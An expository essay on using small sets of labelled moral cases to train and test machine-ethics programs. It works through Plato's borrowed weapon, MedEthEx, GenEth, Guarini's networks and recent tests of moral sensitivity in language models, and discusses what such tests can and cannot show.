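# Small sets of labelled moral cases as a testbed for machine ethics, and their limits

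## What a labelled moral case is, and why one would collect them

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account in what they judge or do. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. The field was still young when Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, asked what a driverless train should do with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They also gave an everyday example, in which a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card at a petrol station almost 2,000 miles from home because the purchase looked suspicious. They asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. Researchers have since built many experimental systems. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, sort them partly by the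 source of their moral guidance, which may be a set of rules, the consequences of actions, or a dataset of examples.

A small set of labelled moral cases is one of the simplest places to start in machine ethics. Its builders write down a few situations, attach a moral verdict to each, and test whether a program can learn or reproduce the verdicts. It is harder to determine what a program's success shows.

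### Principles and examples

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished two main approaches to building a moral machine, top-down and bottom-up, along with hybrids of the two.

In the top-down approach, builders choose a moral principle and write it into the program. For each available action, a utilitarian program, for instance, multiplies the size of each affected person's gain or loss by its duration and probability, then adds up the products. It picks the action with the highest total. Zhong and colleagues record that other builders have started from Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war or the Highway Code.

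This route is appealing because anyone can read the principle and argue with it. But most people accept more than one principle, and principles conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that any of them can give way to another in a particular situation. In an example from Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), you have promised to clean out your elderly parents' gutters today, but as you leave, a friend to whom you owe a favour rings because their car has broken down. Ross had no method for settling such conflicts beyond intuition about the case at hand. A program has no such intuition, so somebody has to specify how much weight it gives each duty.

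In the bottom-up approach, builders supply verdicts on particular situations and have a learning program look for a pattern in them. The reason for doing this is that, as Allen and colleagues point out, engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but nobody has a clear specification of moral behaviour. A good chess program wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves a clean floor, but there is no comparable test for a robot that must choose between helping a stranger and finishing its owner's errand. People who could never write the specification can still judge that a certain act would be wrong in a particular situation, and labelled cases make use of that ability.

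Learning also has drawbacks. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a guide for researchers compiled by the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology), lists several. People may be unable to inspect what a program has learned. The program may misinterpret the context of an example. It may also overfit, which means that it fits accidental features of the examples it has seen and fails on others. The survey describes learning over limited domains as more promising. Many projects combine the two routes. For example, the Andersons took their list of duties from a textbook of medical ethics and had a program learn from cases how to weigh them.

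### The borrowed weapon

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930) contains an early example of a labelled case. Socrates asks whether justice is simply telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He imagines that a man borrows weapons from a sane friend, who later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates thinks everyone would admit that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus agrees. One situation with an agreed verdict was enough to defeat a general rule, which is one reason to collect such cases.

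The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the case as a conflict between two norms, repaying debts and protecting others from harm. The conflict is easy to resolve because protecting people matters more, and the borrower can return the weapon later, when the owner no longer poses a threat. An easy case suits a first experiment because nobody has to settle a dispute about the right answer before running the program.

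A simple program needs something more regular than a story. Take four facts, each of which either holds or does not:

- the borrower promised to return the weapon;
- the owner is asking for it now;
- returning it now would endanger someone;
- the owner earlier agreed to a delay.

The loan, the request and the danger come from Plato. The promise and the agreed delay are additions. The promise gives the borrower a further reason to return the weapon, and the delay gives a further reason to keep it. Four yes/no facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 situations, and in each one we can ask whether it is wrong for the borrower to keep the weapon for now. Here are three of the sixteen, with verdicts.

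| Situation | Borrower promised | Owner asks now | Return endangers someone | Owner agreed to a delay | Keeping it for now is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | wrong |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | permissible |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | permissible |

Situation B is Plato's case with a promise added. A differs from B only in the danger and from C only in the agreed delay. The verdict on C is more open to dispute than the verdict on B, since one could reasonably think that an owner is free to change his mind about a delay. The label "permissible" is also weaker than Socrates' view of B. He thinks that handing the weapon over would be unjust, so keeping it is required, and a scheme with only two labels cannot record the difference between permissible and required.

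Formally, a labelled case is a pair (x, y). The x is a description of a situation, here a row of four yes/no values, and the y is a verdict label, the recorded judgement on that situation. Situation A is the pair ((yes, yes, no, no), wrong). A dataset is a finite set of such pairs,

D = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

and the table is a dataset with n = 3. Nothing in the definition restricts x to yes/no facts. It can be a paragraph of ordinary English, and y can be a number, such as the share of people who voted "wrong". A learning program has to produce a function f that gives a verdict for every possible x, including the thirteen situations missing from the table, although 8,192 different ways of filling in those thirteen agree with all three rows.

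The notation hides an ambiguity in the label. "Wrong" may mean that people judge keeping the weapon to be wrong, a descriptive claim that a survey could check. Or it may mean that keeping the weapon is wrong, a normative claim that could be true even if most people denied it. Definitions of the field's aim reflect both readings. Anderson and Anderson want the behaviour of machines to be ethically acceptable. EthicsNet's *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, the web page for a 2018 competition to design a moral dataset, describes techniques that bring machines' decisions into line with "the cultural and moral expectations of society". In a society that expects slavery, a program could meet EthicsNet's standard and still fail the Andersons'. The same dataset can serve either aim, but the meaning of a high score would depend on which aim it served.

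### What makes it a sandbox

The borrowed-weapon table is a very small sandbox, a closed set of cases where the builders set the facts and the options and no answer has real consequences. A real borrower would have to work out whether the friend is mad or merely angry, whereas the program is given "return endangers someone: yes". A real borrower could also stall, send for the friend's family, or lie about where the weapon is (Socrates adds that one should not always tell such a man the truth), but the program can only answer "wrong" or "permissible".

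These restrictions make experiments possible. When the facts are fixed, a wrong answer cannot come from bad information, so the builders know that the fault lies in the judging or in the label. They can also change one fact, run the program again and see whether the verdict changes. But the restrictions also make the cases less realistic. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* considers the same trade-off for a much more ambitious project, testing ethical systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. Real-world tests would be slower and less varied than simulated ones, but values such as courage and love are complex features of the world, and a simulation may lose much of what matters about them. The survey tentatively suggests building simulated environments about as ethically complex as reality, which would make them far more complex than cases with four yes/no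 facts.

A program trained in a sandbox is normally a prototype, a small working version built to learn from. Its builders can find out with little effort whether the method picks up any pattern in the verdicts, and whether they know their own views well enough to fill in every cell. Allen and colleagues hoped that laboratories might use such prototypes to test how far common ethical theories are suited to computation. If a prototype fails on sixteen situations, its builders learn something definite about the method or the description, but if it succeeds, they still have results for only those sixteen situations.

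### Training, testing and finding gaps

People collect labelled cases to train a program, to test one, and to find gaps in their own moral view, and they often don't keep these purposes separate. The aim of EthicsNet, for example, was a single collection that would both teach machines and serve as a benchmark for comparing them.

Training means adjusting a program until its answers match the labels. A very simple learner for the borrowed weapon has four weights, one for each fact, all starting at zero. It adds up the weights of the facts that hold and answers "wrong" if the total is above zero and "permissible" otherwise. When it answers "permissible" but the label is "wrong", it raises the weight of every fact that holds in that case by one. When it makes the opposite mistake, it lowers those weights by one. If the builders keep showing it A and B in turn, it makes five mistakes and then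 settles on weights of 1 for the promise, 1 for the request, −2 for the danger and 0 for the agreed delay. A then scores 1 + 1 = 2, which gives "wrong", and B scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which gives "permissible", so both answers match their labels.

That match proves little, since a program could achieve it by storing the two rows and looking them up. Builders therefore keep some labelled cases back. Testing means running the trained program on these held-out cases without any further adjustment, and the usual measure of success is accuracy:

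accuracy = (number of test cases for which f(x) = y) ÷ (number of test cases).

Suppose C is held out. The agreed delay was absent from both A and B, so its weight stayed at zero during training. C scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the program outputs "wrong", but the label is "permissible". Training accuracy is two out of two, and test accuracy is zero out of one. Better results are possible with few examples, at least in a narrow domain. Anderson and Anderson report that their medical program, after training on four of eighteen possible types of case, gave the right answer for the other fourteen.

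A high accuracy score can mislead even when the test is fair. Suppose the builders label all sixteen weapon situations and judge keeping the weapon to be wrong in only two. A program that always answers "permissible" then scores fourteen out of sixteen, or 87.5 per cent, without using any facts about the situations. Accuracy also measures only agreement with the labels, so if the builders have mislabelled C, a program that repeats their mistake earns a point.

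Labelled cases can also reveal gaps in how situations are described, even without a program that learns. Anderson and Anderson point out that if two dilemmas have the same recorded profile but ethicists recommend different actions, the description either omits a morally relevant feature or measures the recorded features too coarsely. Formally, the dataset contains (x, y) and (x, y′) with y ≠ y′, so no function f can get both right. For example, a colleague might propose another situation with exactly the facts of A but insist that keeping the weapon is permissible. Asked why, she explains that the "owner" had stolen it. The builders would then have to add a fifth fact, rightful ownership, which would increase the number of situations from sixteen to thirty-two.

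A clash like this makes training harder, and a builder in a hurry would delete one of the two cases. But the pair may be the most useful in the dataset for finding out what the description has missed. The Andersons began with medical dilemmas partly because ethicists agree more in medicine than elsewhere. This is sensible for training and testing, but it excludes many of the cases that would teach the builders most about their own views. The Andersons expect their framework to help with disputed dilemmas eventually, if only by revealing exactly what the disagreement is about.

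### The proposal in 2017 and 2018

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for brainstorming at Beneficial AI 2017, covers a very large number of research topics and gives learning from labelled cases a single sentence. Mallah writes that machine learning from human-labelled data "may be a plausible method of bootstrapping moral features" relevant to human-like experiences. A feature is a property that a program uses to tell cases apart, as the weapon program uses danger, and bootstrapping means getting a process going from a small start. On this reading, labelled cases might give a machine its first stock of morally relevant properties, and other methods would have to do the rest. Mallah doubts that explicit specification can go much further. He reports the view that, for agents that act powerfully across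 many domains, spelling out preferences in the style of near-term machine ethics may not be practical.

In June 2018 EthicsNet, a non-profit organisation chaired by Nell Watson, announced its Guardians' Challenge, which offered up to $10,000 in prizes for ideas on how to build a dataset of considerate behaviour (EthicsNet 2018). Its model was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that researchers had used to train and compare programs for recognising objects. Watson wanted a "storybook" from which machines could learn to be as kind as a well-raised young child or a friendly dog. This puts the project closer to everyday acts, such as picking up a dropped wallet, than to dilemmas about runaway trains. EthicsNet asked for designs before it collected data because it thought that many ways of building the dataset could lead to a dead end. It announced five winners on 2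 September.

One entrant, who publishes as greentfrapp, asked why ImageNet had worked and how far the same conditions hold in ethics. ImageNet's size was only part of the reason. Annotators, the people who supply the labels, agree far more readily about what an image shows than about whether an act is right. The task was also narrow, since the annual contest used a thousand possible labels for each image, and accuracy gave every research group the same clear target. The entrant then considered and rejected a plan to build a moral dataset from short titles on online forums, labelling each one ethical, neutral or unethical according to the forum it came from. greentfrapp argued that a program that did well on this dataset would be a text classifier much like a spam filter. It would perform just as well if every word in the dataset were replaced with another, such as "help" with "giraffe".

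The argument holds for a program that learns from the dataset alone, because all it can learn is which words accompany which labels. The argument is weaker for a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A language model already contains a good deal of information about how people use the word "help", which the swap would discard. Even so, it could score well on such titles by recognising the style of each forum, without using information about what makes an act kind or unkind.

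## Early programs that learned from a few cases

The builders of early programs that learned moral verdicts translated each case by hand into numbers, stock phrases or a formal description. None of the programs read ordinary prose, so they could not have picked up the style of an internet forum. Translating the cases was slow, so there were few of them, and readers can still check some of the results with pencil and paper.

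### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, first built Jeremy, a program that used no cases. It did the utilitarian arithmetic of gains, losses and probabilities, using rough ratings that a user typed in. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that they moved on because most ethicists think utilitarianism clashes with intuition, since it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The team turned to several duties of the kind Ross described, and tried to learn from cases which duty should give way when duties conflict.

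The result, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score from +2 to −2 for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. On harm, +2 means the option will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably allow preventable severe harm. The scores for doing good measure improvements in the patient's quality of life in the same way. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous refusal rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as lack of money,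 and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

Three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them. The verdicts came from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

| The patient refuses | Try again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Accept (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Verdict | Better option minus the other |
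|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| safe surgery for a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

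MedEthEx learns from the differences in the last column. Each row is a positive example, a comparison in which the option named first is better. Reversing the signs in a row gives a negative example, so the four cases yield eight examples.

To find a rule, the program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. Here each condition is a lower limit on one of the differences. Take the chemotherapy case, (+2, +2, −2). The search can start from limits of −4 on all three duties, which every comparison passes, and then has to shut out the negative examples:

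- antibiotic reversed: (+4, +4, −3)
- rumours reversed: (0, +2, −2)
- chemotherapy reversed: (−2, −2, +2)
- facial growth reversed: (0, −4, +2)

Raising the autonomy limit to −2 excludes the antibiotic example, whose value is −3. Raising the harm limit to 1 excludes the other three, whose values are 0, −2 and 0. The chemotherapy case still passes, and the benefit limit can stay at −4, where it has no effect. So one option beats another if it is better on harm by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.

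The harm limit comes from two cases. The man who believed the rumours and the man who denied his cancer have the same scores for benefit and autonomy, but only the cancer patient faces harm. The ethicists would accept the first man's refusal and challenge the cancer patient's, and harm is the only recorded feature that can account for the difference.

Write H, B and A for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy between an option and its rival. With the limits that have no effect left out, the learned principle prefers the option if any of these lines holds:

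- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Under the learned rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the patient would otherwise suffer any harm or lose a large benefit, and should accept every other refusal. Anderson and colleagues concluded that they had solved, at least within a narrow domain, the problem of how to decide between competing duties in ethical theory. They also thought the result supported Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. It gives that view little support, because the program recovered a ranking that was already in the ethicists' verdicts on the rumours and the chemotherapy.

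Every line of the principle is a set of lower limits, so an option that wins with certain scores must also win with higher ones. This explains the program's success on twelve of the other fourteen cases. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept the eight fully autonomous refusals with less at stake. One more answer follows from the rumours case and three from the chemotherapy case. The program had to go beyond such inferences only in the two cases where a refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm or severe harm, but the treatment would not otherwise improve the patient's life.

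Still, a simpler learner with fixed weights, like the borrowed-weapon learner, would have failed. The team rejected fixed weights as unable to express how the duties are related, and two of the four training cases are enough to show this. Let h, b and a be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so 3a would have to be greater than 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

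### GenEth and the car that takes over

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor to MedEthEx that starts with no duties, whereas MedEthEx started with three. An ethicist enters a case, marks the better option and names the features that matter, and the program adds those features to its list. One example is a car whose automatic control can take over from the driver. The numbers below give the better option's advantage on avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

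| Situation | Better option | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0, 0, +2, 0, 0 |
| The driver keeps drifting out of lane on an empty road | take control | 0, +2, −2, 0, 0 |
| The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control | 0, 0, +2, −2, +2 |
| The driver brakes for a hay bale with another vehicle close behind | take control | +1, 0, −2, 0, +4 |
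| The driver is speeding heavily for no apparent reason | take control | 0, 0, −2, +4, 0 |
| The driver has not braked for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | take control | 0, 0, −2, 0, +2 |

After the first case, GenEth had a single condition, that an option must not be worse on the driver's autonomy by 2 or more. In practice, this meant the car should leave the driver alone. The case of the drifting driver contradicted this condition, because taking control was better there despite a loss of exactly 2 on autonomy. The program therefore tightened the condition and added an alternative based on lane-keeping. The hospital case added the last two features. The hay bale case required a wider range of scores, because the vehicle behind made the danger greater than the existing scale could represent.

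After six cases the principle had five alternative conditions, and an option needed to meet only one of them to be preferred. The first three required it to be better by at least 1 on staying in lane, on avoiding collisions, or on preventing imminent harm. The fourth required it to be better by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit and not worse by 2 or more on imminent harm. The fifth required only that it not be worse than its rival by 2 or more on any of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or imminent harm. Anderson and Anderson summarise the principle as keeping to the lane, avoiding collisions and harm, and preventing speeding unless it may be saving a life.

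They also say that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted car would have to do. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car could swerve into an empty lane. Under the principle, swerving is preferable to staying because it is better on imminent harm, but staying is also preferable to swerving because it is better on lane-keeping. The learning method guarantees consistency only for the six training cases. But a reader can quickly find this fault and trace it to the case of the drifting driver, whose road was empty, and the ethicist can repair it by adding the example of the child as a new case.

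To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had been trained on, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. The most disputed domain was refused treatment, the dilemma used in MedEthEx, although part of the reason for starting with medicine had been that ethicists agree more there.

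Rewording the questions to point more clearly at the ethical features would probably raise agreement, as Anderson and Anderson suggest, but it would also bring the questions closer to the program's own description of the cases. The ethicists would then have less chance to object that the description had missed something.

### Guarini's networks

The Andersons wanted a principle that people could read. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, asked whether a program could sort cases without one. Jonathan Dancy, a defender of particularism (the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles), had suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the labels.

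Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the first experiment, in which Guarini trained a network on 22 cases where Jack kills Jill or Jill kills Jack, with a few words of circumstance. If the killing saved innocent lives, the label was "permissible"; if Jack made a lot of money from it, the label was "impermissible". Guarini then tested the network on 38 further cases, and it classified them relatively well. Its errors depended on the training set. If a case with Jack as the killer had no exact counterpart with Jill as the killer, the network could come to treat men and women differently. Wallach left open whether larger sets would remove such biases. With only 22 cases, an experimenter can find a missing counterpart by reading through them.

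Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that non-trivial classification might be possible without moral principles but that reclassification, or revising a verdict, was "more problematic". People often reclassify a case when they notice that it resembles another and can't find a difference that would justify treating the two differently. Guarini's network had no explicit representation of what made two cases alike, and it could not give reasons for its outputs. Guarini could have changed a label and retrained the network, but a person would still have had to reconsider the case.

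Guarini later trained a larger network, though still tiny by present standards, on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Each case began with Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, and most also included at least one of six motives or eight consequences. The network had 8 input units, 24 hidden units, and 24 context units that served as a working memory. It received each case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then the motive, and its final output had to be near 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible.

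Guarini trained the network in two ways. The first gave it a verdict to match only after the whole case had been entered, while the second made it classify the case at each stage as the phrases were entered. The staged method was always faster, and some networks could learn only that way. It also required someone to supply verdicts on fragments as well as on whole cases.

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, then examined the trained network's 24 hidden units. Each case produces a level of activity in every unit, and these 24 values define a point in 24-dimensional space. Permissible cases lay on one side of zero and impermissible ones on the other along the direction in which the points varied most.

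Guarini modelled one of the impermissible cases on abortion after rape. In it, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The philosopher Judith Thomson had compared such a pregnancy to waking up attached to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Some people accept that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist but reject abortion after rape, then change their minds when they see the similarity. Guarini had trained the network on the verdicts these people start with, so letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was labelled permissible and killing for the same reason was labelled impermissible.

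The network classified Jill's act as impermissible, but the act's point lay closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured this by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is scattered. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A point 6 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 3 is at distance 2, while a point 4 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 1 is at distance 4. Guarini suggests that a person may be open to persuasion about a case that is classified one way but lies closer to the other group.

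This is an attractive picture of how someone can sense a likeness before being able to explain it, but it is weaker evidence that the network had found a moral likeness on its own. Many training cases that mentioned escape from a burden or an invasion of privacy were already labelled "permissible", so training on those labels had moved Jill's case in that direction. Guarini also admits that there are many ways to measure similarity and that the best one is not always obvious. The network also did not change its verdict, which would have required a further process to compare cases and act on the result.

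### Programs that compare cases, and an environment without verdicts

Bruce McLaren's programs left moral judgments to people. Truth-Teller compared the reasons for and against telling someone the truth in two dilemmas and wrote out the comparison. SIROCCO took a new engineering ethics problem and searched an archive of problems on which an American engineering society's ethics board had already given opinions. Anderson and Anderson describe it as predicting which stored principles and cases are relevant to a new dilemma, without judging the dilemma itself.

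McLaren asked professional ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's comparisons, much as they might grade a student's. He scored SIROCCO by how well the principles and past cases it retrieved matched those the board had cited, and it did better than an ordinary text search. The board's citations are a kind of label, but they record what is relevant to a problem rather than what anyone should do about it. Retrieving past cases is useful in a field where principles are vague. An engineer learns little from a principle such as putting public safety first until she sees how the board applied it to a particular bridge or report. But the user also has more to do, because the program may retrieve several useful precedents that support different conclusions. McLaren's programs also required a lot of manual work, because someone had to write every case as a formal description of who did what.

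Julia Haas's *Moral Gridworlds* (2020) proposes a different kind of testbed. A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, usually a board of squares, in which a program moves about and receives rewards. In Haas's version, modelled on a standard experiment in behavioural economics, the program would learn to trade monetary profit against fair dealing. It would learn from the consequences of its own choices rather than from labelled cases. The paper is a theoretical proposal, so it has no results to compare with those of MedEthEx or Guarini's networks. Someone would also have to decide how much reward fairness earns, which is a moral judgement expressed as a number, much like the Andersons' scores.

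### The search for shared test cases

All these builders tested their programs on their own examples, so nobody could tell whether one program was better than another. *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026), a student project outline, notes that researchers have evaluated most such systems on one or two simple problems, ranging from whether it is ethical to give a girl flowers to how an autonomous car should behave in a collision.

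In 2018 Bjørgen and colleagues tried to fix this with *Cake, death, and trolleys*, for which they crowdsourced a small set of dilemmas. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find several faults with the set, which Dennis and Slavkovik had helped to make. The dilemmas were in unstructured ordinary language, nobody had assessed how useful each one was, and they needed further work before any program could use them. The set is no longer readily available.

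The 2026 outline proposes a successor, modelled on a similar library of examples about trust in autonomous systems. It calls for a standard template for describing ethical problems, a database with a representative sample from the literature, and a trial of existing programs on that database. This work is still only planned, and the outline anticipates difficulty in assigning verdicts because the correct answer to many of the published problems is unclear.

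Other collections exist, including a set of dilemmas for a robot that looks after elderly people, but Dennis and colleagues know of none used outside the team that made it. They partly blame the field's preference for dilemmas. One of their examples is Hal, a diabetic who will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes her insulin. People can debate Hal's case at length, but someone thinking of buying a household robot is more likely to ask whether it would interrupt its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. Very few of the early test cases cover that kind of situation.

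A common template would make programs easier to compare, but it would also fix in advance which features of a problem people record. MedEthEx and GenEth show how much can depend on the choice of features.

### What the builders supplied by hand

The man with the facial growth has resigned himself to life as an outcast, and the doctor believes that he is refusing surgery because he is depressed. The builders therefore scored his refusal as less than fully autonomous, and under the learned principle the doctor should try again. If they had scored it as fully autonomous, the doctor should accept it. The builders had to answer the hard moral question, whether a person's resignation to his lot is really his own, before they gave the program any numbers.

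The objection is that the builders make most of the moral decisions when they choose and score the features, which leaves little for the program to learn. Even the scale of the scores affects how much is left. Fixed weights failed in MedEthEx because accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored only +2 on autonomy. Had the builders written +8, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy would have given the same answers as the learned principle in all eighteen cases. The special importance of a fully autonomous choice would then have been part of the encoding, and nobody would have described it as something the program had learned. Zhong and colleagues in effect agree with the objection. They sort systems by their source of moral guidance, and they list MedEthEx under rules, because its duties come from a textbook of medical ethics, and McLaren's work under examples.

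GenEth was partly an answer to this. Anderson and Anderson stress that it starts with no knowledge of features, duties or degrees, and acquires them only as an ethicist enters cases. If the ethicist recorded only "speeding" for both the driver on the way to hospital and the driver with no excuse, the program would detect the contradiction, and the ethicist would have to refine the description, as the builders did for the stolen weapon. On this view, the builders do supply the features, but the cases force them to do so openly. When two ethicists disagree, the program can show whether they differ over which features are present, to what degree, or how much each one counts.

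That is a good reply to the charge that the features are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the charge that people do the moral work, because the program detects only that something is missing and a person has to work out what. Detection also depends on someone entering a case that exposes the gap. GenEth can suggest what type of case might refine its principle, which might well lead an ethicist to the child and the empty lane, since harm and lane-keeping are already on its list. A consideration that no one has yet named is harder to find this way. In the hospital case, for example, speeding scores well on preventing imminent harm because of the passenger, but the people crossing the road along the route have no separate score, and none of the other five cases would have produced a contradiction that revealed the omission.

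The principle's small size is also both an advantage and a limitation. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a principle surveyable if it is short enough for a person to reason with consciously. He grants that the Andersons' method produced a surveyable principle, but notes that the domain was very limited. The principle's four lines cover eighteen cases about refused treatment. The team next planned to add a fourth duty, justice, to MedEthEx, and they were not sure that bioethicists would agree about the cases.

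## What the description of a case puts in and leaves out

A language model takes ordinary prose as input, so its builders don't have to turn each case into numbers as the Andersons did. But somebody still has to write the prose, and the writer makes many of the same choices. Plato's story of the borrowed weapon contains only a few facts. A real borrower would also have seen the owner's clothes, the state of the room and the people in the street, and would have had to notice for himself which of these mattered.

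### Facts that somebody has already chosen

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation "moral sensitivity". They argue that the writers of test cases usually exercise it for the model, in several ways. Writers keep only the details whose moral importance is obvious, and cut anything striking but irrelevant, such as the weather or a brand name. They choose verbs that signal what is at stake, such as "steal", "lie" and "save", and present the story as a dilemma that ends in a question. By convention, people in ordinary conversation mention things because they matter, so a reader can also treat every remaining detail as a clue.

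In one published case, Emma reviews technology for a large online following, and a popular company sends her a product that she finds poor and potentially harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly and risk damaging the company's reputation, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. The description states the harm, the relationship and both options, so a model only has to weigh them.

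In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases. Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 papers, everyday scenes invented for the test in 24, and real-world cases in only 14 (some papers used more than one kind). They judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the relevant details.

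Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual practice to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent. Their survey can't support that figure, because it counts types of test and does not measure how hard it is to notice a moral problem compared with weighing it. The three researchers also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. But the survey's counts show that a high score on a typical test reveals little about whether a model would notice a moral problem that nobody had pointed out. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing models on the unedited data that working AI agents act on, including long stretches in which nothing morally important happens.

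### Words that carry the verdict

A thick term is a word that describes and evaluates at once, such as "cruel" or "betrayed". Here is the borrowed weapon with some thick terms:

> A man entrusted his sword to a friend, who promised to give it back on request. One evening the man asked for it. He had not slept for four days, and he said that his neighbour had poisoned the well. The friend treacherously betrayed him and kept the sword.

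And here it is without them:

> A man left his sword with a friend, who promised to give it back on request. One evening the man asked for it. He had not slept for four days, and he said that his neighbour had poisoned the well. The friend kept the sword.

A program could label the first version "wrong" from the words "treacherously betrayed" alone. If the last sentence were "The friend bravely protected the neighbour by keeping the sword", the same program could answer "permissible", although the promise, the request and the sleepless man would be the same. In the second version, no word indicates the answer and no sentence mentions danger, so the program has to infer the danger by connecting the lack of sleep, the accusation and the sword.

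Removing every thick term has drawbacks. "Betrayed" also conveys information, such as that one person relied on another, and a writer who deletes the word may need a longer phrase to replace it. Some facts are difficult to state neutrally. The column "return endangers someone" in the borrowed-weapon table already contains a judgement about the man's state of mind and what he is likely to do, just as "fully autonomous" did in MedEthEx. People also describe their own problems in loaded language. Someone who writes "my sister betrayed me" is offering an interpretation, and a test without thick terms could not show whether a model accepts such interpretations too readily.

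### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues find three faults in earlier tests. First, the tests rely on ready-made cases. Second, most of them score verdicts, which rewards a model for predicting what people will say. They compare such a model to a program that predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, including the common mistakes, without being good at mathematics. Third, few tests check whether a model can recognise that it needs more information.

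Their own test scores five abilities. For each case, the person or model answering has to:

- identify up to five morally relevant features;
- divide 100 points of importance among them;
- give a reason why each one matters;
- combine the reasons into a conclusion about what to do;
- say what further information might be relevant.

The first experiment used twelve published cases, including Emma's. Six language models answered them, and so did 22 members of the public. A further 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each ability. Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each competitor i a score βᵢ such that

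probability that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

The public's score is fixed at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so its answer would beat the public's about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities.

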